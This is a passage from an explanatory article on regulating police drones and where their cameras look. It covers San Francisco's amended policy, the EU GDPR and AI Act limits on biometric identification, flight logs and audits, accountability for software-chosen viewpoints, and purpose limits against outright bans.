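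The department also credits drones with helping to reduce crime. A spokesman told KTVU that crime fell by 25 per cent in 2025 and by another 20 per cent in the first part of 2026. The city introduced plate readers and other cameras in the same period, so these figures cannot show how much the drones contributed.

The comparison with an ordinary officer is the weakest of the department's arguments. In Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, Beryl Lipton of EFF points out that a police officer isn't allowed to peek into her back garden whenever they want. Federal law may let an officer look from a plane, but the expense used to keep such flights rare. Even if a department has no interest in watching protests now, its next chief could decide otherwise. The Public Defender's Office cites a newspaper report that police flew drones over San Francisco's Pride celebrations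 for more than five hours in June 2024.

The criticism had some effect. In October the police commission voted 5–1 for an amended version, according to *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026). The amended version bars "general surveillance", and officers would need a warrant to use a drone explicitly to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. The supervisors must still approve it.

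The warrant rule is one of the few American rules that apply to aiming, but its reach depends heavily on the word "explicitly". If an officer tells a drone to follow a suspect and its software picks a viewpoint that takes in six yards, nobody has explicitly looked into any of them. The amended version also allows flights for "public safety", which could cover most of what the June draft did. The city could close the gap left by "explicitly" by applying the rule to what the camera shows, regardless of intent, and requiring software that lets the drone cross yards but not film them.

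### The European rules

European data protection law applies as soon as a machine collects personal data, even if it stores nothing. The GDPR also requires data protection by design, which means an organisation must build in safeguards when it chooses its equipment and maintain them while the equipment is in use. By default, the organisation may process only the personal data needed for each purpose. This limits how much it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. In principle, a company that deploys security robots should therefore be able to explain why they carry high-resolution cameras and why their routes pass the staff canteen.

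This duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data. A manufacturer that sells a robot may not be bound by the duty, even if it wrote the objective that determines where the robot looks. Private individuals are exempt for purely household activities. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption by ruling that it did not cover a man whose home camera also filmed the street.

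A separate directive applies to police, who must not collect excessive data for their purpose. The AI Act adds a prohibition. Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means comparing people's faces or other bodily features with a database, at a distance and without significant delay, to find out who they are. It makes three exceptions, where the use is strictly necessary:

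- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a country must pass its own law to permit the use. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may search only for the person they have named.

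The prohibition has applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left it in force but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this type from August 2026 to December 2027. The delayed duties include the rules for identifying people in footage after the event, for which police will usually need approval within 48 hours, and a rule that two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

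The AI Act's prohibition covers identifying people, not choosing where to point a sensor. A drone that follows "the woman in the green coat" across a city without comparing her face with a database is probably outside it, even if it follows her home. The general rules on necessity would still apply, but a court would judge afterwards whether the observation was necessary.

### Records of where the machine looked

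The flight logs that cities now publish cannot be used to enforce rules about where a drone points its camera. San Francisco's logs give the date, reason, case number, location and duration of each flight, but not where the camera pointed. Even these basic entries are unreliable. *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found vague and missing data. When one log entry recorded a welfare check as a criminal investigation, nobody could have spotted the error from the log alone. It came to attention because the video leaked.

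European police law has the same weakness. Police must log when they collect data and when they consult them, but the log has to show a justification only for consulting or disclosing them. Police must therefore log why an officer searched a drone's recording, but not why the drone made it.

Logs that did contain reasons have exposed questionable uses. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched license plate readers across the country for a woman and gave an abortion as the reason. The sheriff's office said it was worried for her safety. In San Francisco, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California alleged that police had opened their plate database to agencies in other states, and that several searches listed reasons related to immigration enforcement. Flight data from Los Angeles showed when drones circled protests, though whether those flights were misuse is disputed.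 After such cases, officers may also learn to enter "investigation" as the reason for every search.

An independent audit can find what a log doesn't show. Baltimore had promised to delete its aerial images after 45 days. The Policing Project, a group at New York University that audited the programme, found that for the first three months the contractor had kept all images indefinitely, partly because of technical problems. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever police made a successful request about that day, as they did for most days. The city had told the court about the 45-day limit as though it were being followed. It deleted about 86 per cent of the images only after the audit.

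A log of sensing actions would record the camera's position, direction and zoom, who or what chose them, and for which target and purpose. It would take little storage. If San Francisco's drones made 700 flights a month of 20 minutes each and logged one line a second, they would produce 840,000 lines a month, or less than 200 megabytes. But the log would also be a record of whom the police watched and where, so a city could publish totals and give the full log only to an auditor.

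The auditor could then compare a random sample with the video. If 2 per cent of flights included an unjustified look, a sample of 150 flights would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one such flight. If only one flight in a thousand did, the chance would be 14 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect frequent unjustified looks, but residents would still need a way to complain about a single flight.

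Somebody also has to be accountable for what the auditor finds. San Francisco's June draft defined drones as aircraft controlled "remotely or autonomously" and treated them as extensions of the officers who operate them. It put a programme manager in charge of compliance but did not mention software that selects targets. An officer in charge of four drones may not have seen what three of them filmed, so it would be unfair to blame that officer for every viewpoint. Doing so would also give the person who configured the software no reason to change it. A better rule would name one person who approves the targets and another who approves the software's settings, and require the log to show which of them made each choice possible.

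### Purpose limits or bans

Many critics of police drones would accept them for a fixed list of purposes. The Public Defender's Office argues that such a list preserves the drones' usefulness, and names California police departments that already limit their drones this way. Chula Vista's and Woodland's policies prohibit general surveillance and general patrol, and Culver City promises that its drones will never fly routine patrols. Under a purpose limit, police can search for a missing child immediately, even if no one foresaw that particular case.

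The main objection is that permitted uses expand over time. Police1 reports that Los Angeles police used their nine drones only in a few kinds of dangerous situations, such as those involving barricaded suspects or explosives, until the city's police commission approved a much wider programme. In San Francisco, supervisors voted in June 2026 to let the public works department use drones to investigate illegal dumping, according to San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026). Each extension may be reasonable by itself, but it is easier to approve once the city owns the drones.

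Others therefore want some kinds of sensing banned whatever the purpose. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public places by their faces, gait, voices or other features. They argued that such systems end anonymity for everyone who passes, since a camera has to scan the whole crowd to find one face. Legislators chose a ban with exceptions. A complete ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a drone has face recognition installed, whereas enforcing a ban with exceptions means reconstructing an officer's reasons for using it. But a complete ban also stops police from using recognition in cases where it would have found a kidnapped child.

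A city could sensibly use both purpose limits and bans on particular acts. Purpose limits work best for decisions that a person makes and can explain, such as whether to launch. They do little to constrain the viewpoints that software picks mid-flight, because almost any viewpoint can serve a lawful purpose. Bans on particular acts, such as filming through windows or running face recognition on a crowd, suit software better, since a designer can write them as constraints and an auditor can test them.

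Neither addresses doubts about whether a city should have drones at all. Before police in Pasadena, California, had acquired any drones, a city commission recommended limiting their use to defined public safety purposes. One critic told Pasadena Now that it was refreshing to see the policy come before the purchase, but that the recommendations assumed the city would buy drones. Another objection reported there was that the recommendations did not address artificial intelligence, which drones use extensively.
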